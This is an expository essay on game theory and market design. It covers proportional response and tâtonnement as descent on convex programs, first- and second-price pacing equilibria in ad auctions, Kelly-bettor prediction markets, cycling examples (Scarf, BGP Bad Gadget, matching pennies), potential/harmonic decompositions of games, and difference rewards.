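Real buyers don't have the artificial payoffs, but a simple bidding rule called proportional response still raises Φ. Each buyer checks what share of their utility came from each good in the last round, then divides their next bids in the same proportions. Suppose the budgets are 3 and 1 and both buyers start by splitting their money equally between the goods. Both prices are 2, and buyer 1 gets three quarters of each good. Two thirds of buyer 1's utility comes from A, so buyer 1 next bids 2 on A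 and 1 on B. By the same rule, buyer 2 bids 1/3 on A and 2/3 on B. The prices move to 2.33 and 1.67, closer to the equilibrium prices of 2.67 and 1.33.

In an ordinary potential game, agents who all move at once can lower the potential. But Kolumbus and colleagues proved that under proportional response, Φ rises whenever any group of buyers updates, unless their bids stay the same. Prices therefore converge even if an adversary decides who updates when, as long as every buyer updates at least once in some fixed number of steps. The proof doesn't show how fast prices converge, and it doesn't cover buyers who respond to outdated information.

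### Price changes as descent

Prices can also reach equilibrium if whoever sets them raises the price of any good that is in short supply and lowers the price of any good that buyers don't want enough of. Economists call this tâtonnement, from the French for groping. It amounts to going downhill on a function of the prices,

φ(p) = Σⱼ pⱼ − Σᵢ Bᵢ log(minⱼ pⱼ/vᵢⱼ).

The minimum inside the logarithm is the least that buyer i can pay per unit of utility. The full function is the dual of the Eisenberg-Gale program, so it restates that program with prices as the unknowns. The prices that minimize it are the equilibrium prices.

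Suppose the budgets are again 3 and 1 and both prices start at 2. Buyer 1 wants 1.5 units of A, and buyer 2 wants half a unit of B. Near these prices, φ equals p_A + p_B − 3 log(p_A/2) − log(p_B/2). Its slope is 1 − 3/p_A = −0.5 in the price of A and 1 − 1/p_B = 0.5 in the price of B. Each slope equals supply minus demand. Raising the price of A in proportion to its shortage and lowering the price of B in proportion to its surplus is therefore a step of gradient descent on φ. As the prices approach equilibrium, φ falls from 4 to about 3.54. Whoever sets the prices needs to know how much people want to buy, but not their values, their budgets or φ.

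Nan, Gao and Kroer (2024), in *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets*, proved that with small enough steps, prices quickly get close to equilibrium, though they may never settle there. Buyer 1 is indifferent between the goods when A costs exactly twice as much as B, but moves the whole budget from one good to the other if that ratio changes slightly, so the prices keep overshooting. Smaller steps keep them closer to equilibrium. Goktas, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2021), in *A Consumer-Theoretic Characterization of Fisher Market Equilibria*, showed that the link between slope and excess demand holds well beyond the linear utilities used here.

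### First-price pacing

Unlike Fisher's buyers, advertisers can keep the money they don't spend. An advertiser typically tells a platform its budget and how much a click is worth to it, and the platform's software then bids for it in many auctions. If bidding the full values would exceed the budget, the software uses pacing, which multiplies all of advertiser i's bids by a single number αᵢ between 0 and 1.

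In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Google's ad exchange and other large exchanges had moved to this format by 2019, when Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues analyzed it in *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets*. They define a first-price pacing equilibrium as a set of multipliers and a division of the ads among the highest bidders such that no advertiser exceeds its budget and every advertiser with money left over has a multiplier of 1. Advertisers with tied bids can share an ad because each "ad" in the model stands for thousands of views.

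Conitzer and colleagues proved that the equilibrium multipliers always exist, are unique, and solve a quasi-linear version of the Eisenberg-Gale program. Quasi-linear means that a dollar an advertiser keeps counts as much as a dollar of ad value. The program maximizes Σᵢ (Bᵢ log uᵢ − δᵢ), where Bᵢ is advertiser i's budget, δᵢ is the money it keeps, and uᵢ is the value of its ads plus δᵢ.

This follows from the earlier derivation. If we define αᵢ as Bᵢ/uᵢ, the condition on value for money becomes pⱼ ≥ αᵢvᵢⱼ, with equality for the advertisers who win ad j. The price is therefore the highest paced bid, and winners pay what they bid. If advertisers can keep money, αᵢ must also be at most 1, and it must equal 1 for anyone who keeps some.

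In the example with two buyers, suppose the values are in dollars and the budgets are $1.50 and $0.50. The multipliers are then 2/3 and 1/3. Buyer 1 bids $1.33 on A and $0.67 on B, and buyer 2 bids $0.33 on A and $0.67 on B. Buyer 1 wins A and a quarter of B, where the bids tie, and buyer 2 gets the rest of B. Both spend their whole budgets, and the goods are divided as in the Fisher market with budgets of 3 and 1. If the budgets were $3 and $1, buyer 1 would buy A for $2 and keep the last dollar, leaving B to buyer 2. Once buyer 1 has more money than it wants to spend, a larger budget gives it no more weight.

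Pacing software also goes downhill on a function. The dual of the quasi-linear program is to minimize

F(α) = Σⱼ maxᵢ αᵢvᵢⱼ − Σᵢ Bᵢ log αᵢ

over multipliers of at most 1. If an advertiser raises its multiplier by a tiny percentage, its payments for the ads it already wins rise by the same percentage. F therefore rises in proportion to the advertiser's spending and falls in proportion to its budget, so its slope is spending minus budget. Software that lowers an advertiser's bids when it overspends and raises them when it underspends is moving down this slope, although F appears nowhere in its code. In the example with budgets of $1.50 and $0.50, each buyer would spend $2 at full bids. As the software lowers the multipliers to their equilibrium values, F falls from 4 to about 3.16.

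Other simple rules also work as optimization methods. *Learning in Markets* (2021) shows that a version of proportional response for quasi-linear buyers is mirror descent, a form of gradient descent suited to dividing up a budget. In *Online Fair Allocation with Best-of-Many-Worlds Guarantees*, Yang, Liao and colleagues (2024) study a rule for allocating items that arrive one at a time. It gives each item to the agent whose total utility would grow by the largest percentage, which is equivalent to agents bidding with multipliers that shrink as their utility accumulates. If the items come from a fixed random source, the agents' average utilities converge to those that maximize Nash welfare, even though the rule uses no information about future items.

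The function that pacing optimizes can still move in the opposite direction from the total value of the ads. Conitzer and colleagues prove that raising a budget can lower this total. In a variation on their example, one ad is worth $100 to a small charity and $3 to a retailer, and each has $1 to spend. The price is $2, each gets half of the views, and the total value is $51.50. If the retailer's budget rises to $2, the price rises to $3, the charity gets only a third of the views, and the total value falls to about $35.

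### An equilibrium that advertisers would want to leave

First-price pacing equilibria are market equilibria, and the advertisers' multipliers are generally not best responses to each other, as *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (Afiouni and Kroer, 2026) states. In a first-price auction, a bidder who cares about cost wants to bid just enough to win, and the right discount varies by auction.

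The gains from leaving can be large. With budgets of $1.50 and $0.50, buyer 1 pays $1.33 for A although the next bid is only $0.33. Buyer 1 could win both goods for about $1 by bidding slightly over $0.33 on A and slightly over $0.67 on B, which would raise its value minus payments from $0.75 to about $2. Even if buyer 1 could change only its single multiplier, it would gain by lowering the multiplier to just above 1/6 and winning A alone for about $0.33.

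*Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) nevertheless describes the outcome as a Nash equilibrium. The two descriptions are compatible because they concern different players. In this paper, each player can choose only a multiplier and wants to win as much value as its budget allows, with no interest in saving money. Pacing software may well behave this way, but an advertiser who wants profit might not.

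This matters less in larger markets. Conitzer and colleagues simulated markets with two to eight bidders and measured how much each could gain by deviating while the others kept their multipliers fixed. When bidders could change only their multipliers, the gain was usually close to zero with six bidders. When they could set each bid separately, the gain was sometimes high, although it fell as markets grew. Bidders with looser budgets tended to gain more. The convex program therefore seems a good guide to large markets in which platforms control bids through multipliers, but it would be a worse guide if advertisers used their own AI agents to set each bid separately.

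### Second-price pacing

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. Pacing has a stronger strategic justification under this rule than under first-price rules. Afiouni and Kroer note that, in standard models, an advertiser can do no better than scale all its bids by one multiplier, so pacing equilibria are also Nash equilibria. But a market can have several pacing equilibria, and they are hard to compute.

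Suppose advertiser 1 values ad A at $10 and ad B at $1, advertiser 2 values ad A at $1 and ad B at $10, and each advertiser has a budget of $0.60. All three rows below are equilibria.

| Multipliers (1, 2) | Advertiser 1 wins | Advertiser 2 wins | Value won (1, 2) | Payments (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | All of A | All of B | $10, $10 | $0.60, $0.60 |
| 1, 0.1 | All of A, 40% of B | 60% of B | $10.40, $6 | $0.50, $0.60 |
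| 0.1, 1 | 60% of A | All of B, 40% of A | $6, $10.40 | $0.60, $0.50 |

When advertiser 1 bids its full values, its $1 bid on B makes B expensive for advertiser 2, which has to scale down its bids to stay within budget. Those low bids make A cheap for advertiser 1, which never has to scale down its own. The roles can also be reversed, and the values and budgets don't determine which advertiser gets the advantage. Under first-price rules, the only equilibrium has both multipliers at 0.06, and each advertiser wins its favorite ad for $0.60.

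*Constant Inapproximability of Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (2025) notes that a second-price pacing equilibrium always exists. *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (2021) proves that finding one is PPAD-hard, so a fast general method would also provide a fast way to find Nash equilibria in two-player games, and nobody knows such a method. In *Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions*, Liu (2026) proves that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard when advertisers with scaled-down bids have to spend only 1% of their budgets, or any other fixed fraction above zero.

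These results concern the worst case. Liu notes that exact equilibria are quick to compute if either the number of bidders or the number of goods is fixed, and according to Conitzer and colleagues, small random markets usually have only one equilibrium. Still, no convex program as easy to solve as the first-price one can describe second-price equilibria in general, unless every PPAD problem has a fast solution. The first-price format has a tractable shared objective and the second-price format is stable against selfish deviations, but neither has both properties. The uniqueness of first-price equilibria also helps statisticians draw inferences from auction data.

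### Pages with several ads

Search pages and social media feeds show several ads at once, often in ranked positions. Afiouni and Kroer proved that the market interpretation of first-price pacing fails in this setting. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the next brings 80. One advertiser values a click at $1 and bids $1, and another bids $0.50. The higher bidder gets the top position and pays $100 for clicks worth $100 to it. The lower position costs $40 and would bring it clicks worth $80. At these prices the higher bidder would rather have the lower position, so the outcome can't be a market equilibrium. The failure can persist even if buyers know they may take only one position per page.

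Afiouni and Kroer show that the convex program also works for any mechanism in which the platform chooses the feasible outcome with the highest total of paced bids and charges each winner its own bid. They assume that the set of outcomes is convex, which the platform can ensure by randomizing, and that values are linear in the amounts received. The function to minimize is still F, but with the sum of the highest bids replaced by the highest total that any feasible outcome achieves. The result covers position auctions and many matching and capacity-sharing systems, and the equilibrium multipliers are still unique.

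They also show that every pacing equilibrium in these mechanisms achieves at least half of the highest possible liquid welfare, which counts the value each advertiser receives only up to its budget. This holds with or without the convexity assumptions.

An advertiser who has spent its whole budget contributes exactly that budget to liquid welfare. Any other advertiser bids its full value, so it contributes exactly what it pays. Liquid welfare in equilibrium therefore equals the platform's revenue, R. In any other outcome, the advertisers who spent their whole budgets in equilibrium can contribute at most those budgets, which add up to at most R. The rest bid their full values, so their total value in that outcome is at most the total of all the paced bids for it. That total is also at most R, because the platform picked the outcome with the highest total. No outcome can therefore have liquid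 welfare above 2R.

The bound can't be improved. Suppose advertisers 1 and 2 each have $1. Advertiser 1 values ad A at $100 and ad B at $1, and advertiser 2 values only A, at $1. In equilibrium, advertiser 1's multiplier is 0.01. It buys B for $0.01 and 99% of A for the remaining $0.99, so liquid welfare is $1.01. Giving A to advertiser 2 and B to advertiser 1 would raise liquid welfare to $2, but would also cut the total value of the ads from about $100 to $2. Liquid welfare leaves out almost all of A's value to advertiser 1 because advertiser 1 has only $1 to spend. An equilibrium with low liquid welfare may therefore do very well by another measure. Like the program, liquid welfare makes an advertiser's influence on the total depend on its budget.

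Xie, Tu and colleagues at LinkedIn computed such equilibria on real advertising data in *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026). They treat all the ad slots on a page as equally good and minimize a function of the logarithms of the bids. Plain descent has the same problem as price adjustment in a linear Fisher market. When two campaigns have nearly equal bids, a tiny change in either bid makes one campaign win or lose a whole block of auctions, so its spending jumps past its budget and its bid cycles. The team smooths the function by letting campaigns with similar bids share slots. The slope of the smoothed function is exactly spending minus budget.

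Xie and colleagues' update brought every active campaign in LinkedIn's data to within 1% of its budget. Without the smoothing, the update left 56% of campaigns more than 1% off budget. The full solver met its stopping rule within 200 steps on each of 23 days. The researchers used first-price rules in their simulated market to make the calculation tractable, and they note that a platform's actual auctions may work differently. Their results are good evidence that the equilibrium can be computed at scale, but don't show that live bidding software reaches it.

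### Prediction markets that learn

A market can also process information as if it were a single learner. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies traders who follow the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximizes the expected logarithm of one's own wealth. If the price is p and trader i believes the event has a higher probability pᵢ, they stake the fraction (pᵢ − p)/(1 − p) of their wealth on it. Traders with estimates below the price bet against the event by the corresponding rule. The fraction doesn't depend on how rich the trader is.

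When the bets on both sides balance, the price p equals the average of the traders' beliefs pᵢ, weighted by their wealth. If the event happens, trader i's wealth is multiplied by pᵢ/p, and if it doesn't, by (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, would multiply the probability that trader i's forecasts are the right ones by the same factors.

Suppose two traders have equal wealth, and one thinks an event has a probability of 0.8 while the other thinks it is 0.4. The price is 0.6. If the event happens, the first trader's share of the wealth rises from 1/2 to (1/2)(0.8/0.6) = 2/3. If the same bet comes up again, the price will be 0.67, even though neither trader has changed their mind, because the trader who was closer to being right now has more of the money.

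Over many bets, this gives the market an accuracy guarantee. Beygelzimer and colleagues score forecasts by log loss, which for each bet is the logarithm of 1 over the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. They prove that the market's total loss exceeds that of any trader i by at most log(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is that trader's initial share of the wealth. If the market's total loss is L and trader i's is Lᵢ, the trader ends up with a share of wᵢ times e^(L − Lᵢ). That share can't exceed 1, so L − Lᵢ is at most log(1/wᵢ). The guarantee holds even though no trader aims to make the price accurate, and it holds for any sequence of events, including one chosen by an adversary. It assumes that traders take prices as given. It also compares the market only with its own traders, so if they all forecast badly, the market may too.

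In a simulation with 100 traders whose beliefs never changed, the price closely followed how often the event had happened so far. Many real bettors stake only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends, which has the same effect as moving their beliefs toward the market price. When all the simulated traders staked a fifth of the recommended amount, the price stayed more volatile and depended more on recent events than on older ones.

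Wealth acts as the market's prior, its starting estimate of who is likely to be right, even though traders may have made their money by means other than good forecasting. If a good forecaster starts with 1% of the wealth, the market's total loss can exceed theirs by at most 4.6. If they start with a millionth, the limit rises to 13.8. A rich trader with poor judgment can keep the price wrong until betting has moved enough money to better forecasters.

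## The case that most groups optimize nothing

Potential games require agents to influence each other's incentives equally, and Fisher markets require fixed budgets. The opposing view is that a group usually has no implicit objective without such restrictive assumptions, even if every member clearly pursues its own.

### Four moves around a circle

Suppose player 1 wins at matching pennies if the coins match, and the stake is 1. Both coins start on heads. At each move, whoever is losing turns their coin over.

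| Move | Coins afterward (player 1, player 2) | Mover's payoff | Value a potential would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Heads, heads | | 0 |
| Player 2 turns | Heads, tails | −1 to 1 | 2 |
| Player 1 turns | Tails, tails | −1 to 1 | 4 |
| Player 2 turns | Tails, heads | −1 to 1 | 6 |
| Player 1 turns | Heads, heads | −1 to 1 | 8 |

The game has no exact potential, because the potential would have to equal both 0 and 8 at two heads. It has no ordinal potential either, because two heads would have to rank above itself.

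The mixed equilibrium doesn't supply an objective either. When both players show heads half the time, either could change strategy alone without gaining or losing, so neither has a reason to stay. If player 2 drifts to 60% heads, player 1 does best by always showing heads. Player 2 then does best by always showing tails, and the players start cycling again.

### Prices that chase each other

Something similar can happen in markets. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that rational consumers can produce almost any pattern of market demand. Their theorem concerns economies in which people earn their income by selling goods they own. The excess demand for a good is the amount people want minus the amount available. If every consumer maximizes a well-behaved utility function, excess demand has three properties:

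- Small price changes cause only small changes in demand.
- Doubling every price changes nothing, because incomes double too.
- The excess demands, each multiplied by its price, add up to zero, because people spend what they earn.

The theorem is that individual rationality implies hardly anything more. For any function with these properties, there is an economy with at least as many rational consumers as goods whose excess demand matches that function at prices not too close to zero.

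This removes the basis for treating price adjustment as optimization. In a Fisher market, raising the prices of scarce goods moves prices downhill on a function. Such a function can exist only if raising the price of good 1 changes demand for good 2 exactly as much as raising the price of good 2 changes demand for good 1, and none of the three properties implies this symmetry. Making consumers more alike doesn't restore it, because Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that the theorem still holds if all consumers have identical preferences and differ only in their fixed shares of total income.

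Herbert Scarf had already built an economy without the symmetry in 1960. Three people each own one unit of a different good. Person 1 owns good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, person 2 owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and person 3 owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. Person 1 sells good 1 for p₁ and can then afford p₁/(p₁ + p₂) units of each good they want. The excess demand for good 2 comes from persons 1 and 2:

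z₂ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂) + p₂/(p₂ + p₃) − 1.

The formulas for the other goods follow the same pattern. All three markets clear only if the prices are equal.

Suppose the prices start at 2, 1 and 1. The excess demands are then 0, 1/6 and −1/6, so the price of good 2 rises and that of good 3 falls. The high price of good 1 makes its owner rich, and that owner wants good 2. Once good 2 is expensive, its owner bids up good 3, whose owner then bids up good 1.

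If prices change continuously in proportion to excess demand, the sum of their squares and their product both stay constant. The prices travel around a closed loop, from (2, 1, 1) to (1, 2, 1) to (1, 1, 2) and back, with each price swinging between 2 and about 0.73. They never approach equilibrium, where all three prices are equal, because equal prices with the same sum of squares would be 1.41 each and have a product of 2.83, not 2. Since the prices keep returning to where they started, no function of the prices can keep decreasing along the loop.

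The cause is the same as in matching pennies. Near equilibrium, a higher price for good 1 raises the demand for good 2, but a higher price for good 2 lowers the demand for good 1 by the same amount.

Scarf's consumers are unusual because they never substitute one good for another. If a higher price for any good raised the demand for all the others, the same adjustment would reach equilibrium. The theorem also shows only what can happen, not how often. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims, as Eckersley did, that markets systematically optimize something.

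### Objectives found afterwards

Macroeconomists often avoid the problem by modeling all consumers as one "representative" individual who maximizes a utility function. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that economists should abandon this approach because it leads to conclusions that are "usually misleading and often wrong", even if every real consumer does maximize utility. In many such models, nobody trades. He also sees unemployment as a failure of coordination, which is hard to study in a model with only one decision-maker.

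Takashi Negishi had supplied a possible defense in 1960. Under standard assumptions, every market equilibrium is Pareto efficient, and Negishi showed that it also maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. In equilibrium, consumer i gets the same utility, λᵢ, from the last dollar spent on each good they buy. If we weight their utility by 1/λᵢ, a small extra amount of a good raises the weighted sum by its market value, whichever of its buyers gets it. Moving goods between people therefore can't raise the sum.

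In the earlier Fisher market with two buyers, each buyer gets 1 unit of utility per dollar when both have a budget of 2, so their weights are equal. When the budgets are 3 and 1, buyer 1 gets 0.75 units per dollar and buyer 2 gets 1.5, so buyer 1's utility has twice the weight of buyer 2's.

But we needed the equilibrium prices to work out these weights, and anyone who knows those prices can already tell what people will buy. The Eisenberg-Gale program avoids this problem because its weights are the budgets, which are fixed before anyone trades. Negishi's function also rules out very little, because if the market had reached a different efficient outcome, other weights would have fitted that one.

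We also can't use the function to predict how the market moves. In Scarf's economy, Negishi's weights are equal, so the function is the sum of the three utilities. If we measure a person's utility by how many matched pairs of goods they get, the sum is highest, at 1.5, when everyone has half a unit of each good they want. People would choose this allocation at equal prices, but prices keep circling around the point where they are equal.

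An objective fitted to data can summarize the past, but if it keeps changing, it is little help in predicting what people will do next. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) built a model economy of varied workers who faced imperfect capital markets and couldn't adjust their hours freely. For a single household's choices to match the economy's totals, its utility function would have to be non-concave or unstable, as economists often find with real US data.

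### Routes that never settle

The internet's routing system permits the same kind of cycle. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately managed networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about the destinations they can reach. Each network uses the route its operator ranks highest among those its neighbors currently offer. If every operator ranked routes by length, the choices would settle on the shortest paths. But BGP lets operators rank routes however they like, and most have commercial reasons to care about more than length.

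Timothy Griffin, Bruce Shepherd and Gordon Wilfong analyzed a small example that they named Bad Gadget. Networks 1, 2 and 3 each have a direct link to the same destination. Network 1 prefers to send its traffic through 2 when 2 is using its direct link, and otherwise uses its own. Network 2 follows the same rule with 3, and 3 with 1. No set of routes is stable, because three networks in a ring can't all do the opposite of the next one.

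Suppose network 1 goes through 2 while the others go direct. The following six moves each give the mover a better route by its own ranking:

1. Network 2 switches to going through 3.
2. Network 1 can no longer use its route through 2, so it goes direct.
3. Network 3 switches to going through 1.
4. Network 2 goes direct.
5. Network 1 switches back to going through 2.
6. Network 3 goes direct, which restores the starting routes.

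The cycle rules out even an ordinal potential, as in matching pennies. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong also proved that deciding whether a given set of rankings has a stable outcome is NP-complete, like finding a near-maximum of an arbitrary potential.

Real internet routing is mostly stable, and Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford offered an explanation in 2001. Operators usually prefer routes through their customers, who pay them, to routes through their providers, whom they pay. They also have no reason to carry traffic between two of their own providers. Gao and Rexford proved that if all operators behave this way, and no network is indirectly its own provider, the routes always settle. This suggests that the stability comes from how operators do business. The protocol doesn't enforce it, so the cycles could return if operators ranked routes differently.

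### Splitting a game into three parts

Most games are neither pure cycles nor exact potential games. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) showed that every finite game splits in exactly one way into a potential part, a harmonic part and a non-strategic part.

To find a game's potential and harmonic parts, we can draw each joint action as a point and connect any two points that differ in one agent's action. We label each connection with how much that agent gains by moving. In a potential game, we can give each point a height so that every gain equals the difference in height between two connected points. In other games, no set of heights fits every gain exactly, so we choose the heights that minimize the sum of squared errors. The height differences make up the potential part, and the errors make up the harmonic part. The errors form cycles because,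 at every point, the errors on moves in and moves out balance.

The non-strategic part is what an agent would get on average across its own actions, given what the others do. Like the dᵢ terms in a potential game, it affects how good an outcome is but not what anyone chooses.

In Yildiz's altered prisoner's dilemma, for example, the gains around the cycle were +1, +2, −1 and −1, which add up to 1 instead of 0. Dividing this surplus equally among the four steps gives a harmonic part of 0.25 per step. Subtracting it leaves gains of 0.75, 1.75, −1.25 and −1.25, which add up to 0 and therefore fit a landscape. On that landscape, mutual defection is 2.5 higher than mutual cooperation. In matching pennies, the harmonic part is the full gain of 2 at every step, so the landscape is flat.

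The surplus in Yildiz's game exists because the influence between the players runs only one way. Player 1 gains 1 by defecting whatever player 2 does, but player 2 gains 1 by defecting if player 1 cooperates and gains 2 if player 1 defects. This kind of imbalance is probably common. For instance, a large shop's pricing program may change what a small shop should charge, while the small shop has little effect on what the large one should charge.

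Candogan and colleagues also calculated how many independent numbers it takes to specify each part. Their formulas give these counts for the two parts that affect choices.

| Group | Potential part | Harmonic part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents with 2 actions each | 3 | 1 |
| 2 agents with 24 actions each | 575 | 529 |
| 4 agents with 2 actions each | 15 | 17 |
| 10 agents with 2 actions each | 1,023 | 4,097 |

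A game has an exact potential only if every number in its harmonic part is zero. For ten agents with two actions each, 4,097 separate numbers must be zero. Almost no game has an exact potential, in the precise sense that random payoffs would meet this condition with probability zero.

### Scoring how much a potential explains

Few games have an exact potential, but many could come close. Bichler, Legacci and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, used the decomposition to define a score from 0 to 1 called potentialness. They measure the size of each part as the square root of the sum of its squared gains. Potentialness is the size of the potential part divided by the sum of the two sizes. In Yildiz's game, the potential part has size 2.60 and the harmonic part 0.50, so the score is 2.60/3.10, or 0.84. Matching pennies scores 0 and the ordinary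 prisoner's dilemma scores 1.

Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games for each of several group sizes, with up to 10 agents or 24 actions. As they added agents or actions, the average score fell and the scores bunched more closely around it. This follows from the counts in the table, because when payoffs are independent random numbers, the squared size of each part is on average proportional to its count. With ten agents and two actions each, the harmonic part is therefore about twice as large as the potential part, for a score of about 0.33. Adding actions lowers the score less than adding agents does. With two agents, the typical score doesn't fall below about 0.5, however many actions they have.

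The researchers then had agents learn to play these games using a no-regret method, whose average payoff approaches that of the best single fixed action in hindsight. In each round, agents shifted probability toward the actions that did best against what the others were currently doing. Within 2,000 rounds, agents rarely converged to an equilibrium in games that scored below 0.4, but usually did in games that scored above 0.6. A typical random game with ten agents scores below 0.4.

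These figures cover only games with a strict pure equilibrium, where any agent that deviated alone would do worse, because this kind of learning can't settle anywhere else. The low-scoring games therefore had a stable outcome, but the agents usually failed to reach it. As random games get larger, the share with a pure equilibrium approaches 63%. So a group with no implicit objective may still have a stable outcome, but it has no function that would lead selfish agents to it.

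The score indicates a tendency, but individual games can be exceptions. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* includes two games that differ in a single payoff, written here as θ.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays B | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

If θ is 0.01, player 1 always prefers B, and the players settle on B, B. If θ is −0.01, player 1 leaves B, B to gain 0.01, and the players then cycle through all four cells forever, with gains of 1, 1 and 2 on the other three steps. Both games have a potentialness of about 0.41.

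Random payoffs are also a poor model of systems that people have designed. Bichler and colleagues calculated scores for several standard auctions and contests between two bidders who know each other's values. First-price and second-price auctions scored much higher than all-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins. The learning method converged in the first two but not in the all-pay auction.

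Bidding in an all-pay auction goes in circles. Suppose two bidders value a prize at $1 and bid in steps of 10 cents. They keep outbidding each other until one bids 90 cents. The other can then do no better than to bid nothing, so the leader cuts their bid to 10 cents, and the bidding starts over. In a first-price auction the loser pays nothing and has no reason to drop out, so the bids stay high.

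The first-price and second-price auctions have identical harmonic parts, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the rule for who wins and that the payment rule can add a stronger or weaker potential. These are single auctions without budgets, so the result doesn't conflict with the hardness of second-price pacing. Private information also helped. When bidders did not know each other's values, the scores rose with the number of values each bidder might have, and agents learned to play an equilibrium even in the all-pay auction.

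Bichler and colleagues also mixed the potential and harmonic parts of each auction in different proportions. Learning began to succeed above a certain score, but that score varied between auctions, so the marks at 0.4 and 0.6 are rough guides. The score is also practical to calculate only for small groups. If each agent has five actions, the main matrix has about ten thousand entries for two agents and on the order of ten million for four.

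### Whether a nearby potential is enough

Defenders of implicit objectives can reply that an approximate potential may be good enough. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* measures the distance between two games by δ, the most that an agent's gain from the same unilateral deviation can differ between them. The paper proves that if a game is within δ of a potential game and agents take turns improving their payoffs, they end up among joint actions where no agent can gain more than δ times the number of joint actions by deviating alone.

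We can derive this limit by following the agents around a cycle of moves. Each move raises the nearby game's potential by at least the mover's gain minus δ. The potential returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so the gains total at most δ times the number of steps. A cycle that visits each joint action at most once has no more steps than there are joint actions.

This guarantee is useful for small groups, but ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, so even a δ of 0.01 allows gains of up to about 10. The agents may do much better than that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

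Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *NePPO*, ask less of the function. It has to match the agents' incentives only around one joint policy, where a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Choose a candidate function Φ and train all the agents as a team to maximize it.
2. For each agent, hold the others' policies fixed and train a new policy that maximizes the agent's own reward.
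3. Add the agent's gain in reward from switching to its new policy to the amount by which Φ falls when it switches.
4. Adjust Φ to make the largest of these sums smaller.

If the training in the first two steps works perfectly, neither amount in step 3 can be negative. One agent's deviation can't raise Φ, because the team policy already makes it as high as any one agent could. The agent's gain in reward is therefore no larger than the sum. If every sum is at most α, no agent can gain more than α by deviating from the team policy, which is all the error bound guarantees. In practice both kinds of training are approximate, and the researchers leave open whether the whole procedure converges.

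They illustrate it with a game that has no potential.

| | Player 2 plays B₁ | Player 2 plays B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A₁ | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| Player 1 plays A₂ | 0.5, 1.75 | 0, 2 |

The candidates for Φ are weighted sums of the two payoffs. With equal weights, the sum is highest at A₂, B₁, where player 1 could gain 0.5 by switching. The method raised player 1's weight to about 0.75, which moves the maximum to A₁, B₁, the game's only equilibrium. In effect, the method searches for Negishi weights outside a market.

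Kalanther and colleagues also tried the method on a series of six games that starts with this one and ends with matching pennies. No player could gain more than about 0.05 by deviating from the policies it found, while independent learners failed to converge in three of the games. In a larger simulation, where some agents gathered food while others chased them, the largest gain from deviating was about 11 with their method, compared with 24 for independent learners and 52 for agents trained on their total reward. The researchers estimated these gains by training one agent to deviate, so a better-trained deviator might have gained more.

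The result for matching pennies shows the limits of this defense. In that series of games, the candidates were functions of the form

Φ(x, y) = −(x − p)² − (y − q)²,

where x and y are the probabilities that each player shows tails, and the method chooses p and q. In matching pennies it found the equilibrium, where both are one half and no player can gain anything by deviating. But selfish players don't climb this function. If player 2 shows tails 60% of the time and player 1 half the time, Φ is −0.01. Player 1 does best by always showing tails, which lowers Φ to −0.26. The function marks where the equilibrium is without describing what selfish players do, so it is not an implicit objective of the game. It can still be useful to a designer who controls the training, because the designer can train the agents on Φ directly.

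## The case for choosing the objective first

Cycles and missing potentials are problems when the agents' payoffs are fixed. A designer who can set the payoffs may be able to avoid both problems by first deciding what the group should optimize and then working out which rewards would lead it there.

In his Nobel lecture, Maskin (2007) calls mechanism design the "engineering" side of economic theory. Most economists start from an existing institution and predict its results, while a mechanism designer starts from the desired results and looks for an institution that would produce them. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) poses the same problem for groups of learning programs, such as those that might control satellites or route network traffic. The designer supplies a "world utility" that rates every possible history of the whole system, then looks for private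 rewards that produce a high world utility when each program learns to pursue its own reward.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has since taken up the problem for more capable systems. Its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* calls for incentives and mechanisms that steer strategic AI agents toward desirable equilibria.

### Difference rewards

Let G(a) be the designer's objective, and let cᵢ be a fixed default action for agent i, such as doing nothing. The agent's difference reward is

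Dᵢ(a) = G(a) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

If agent i switches from aᵢ to bᵢ while the others keep their actions, the subtracted term stays the same, because it depends only on what the others do. The agent's gain is therefore

Dᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = G(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

By definition, this makes G an exact potential. The game therefore has no harmonic component, however many agents it has, and the group's implicit objective is the one the designer chose.

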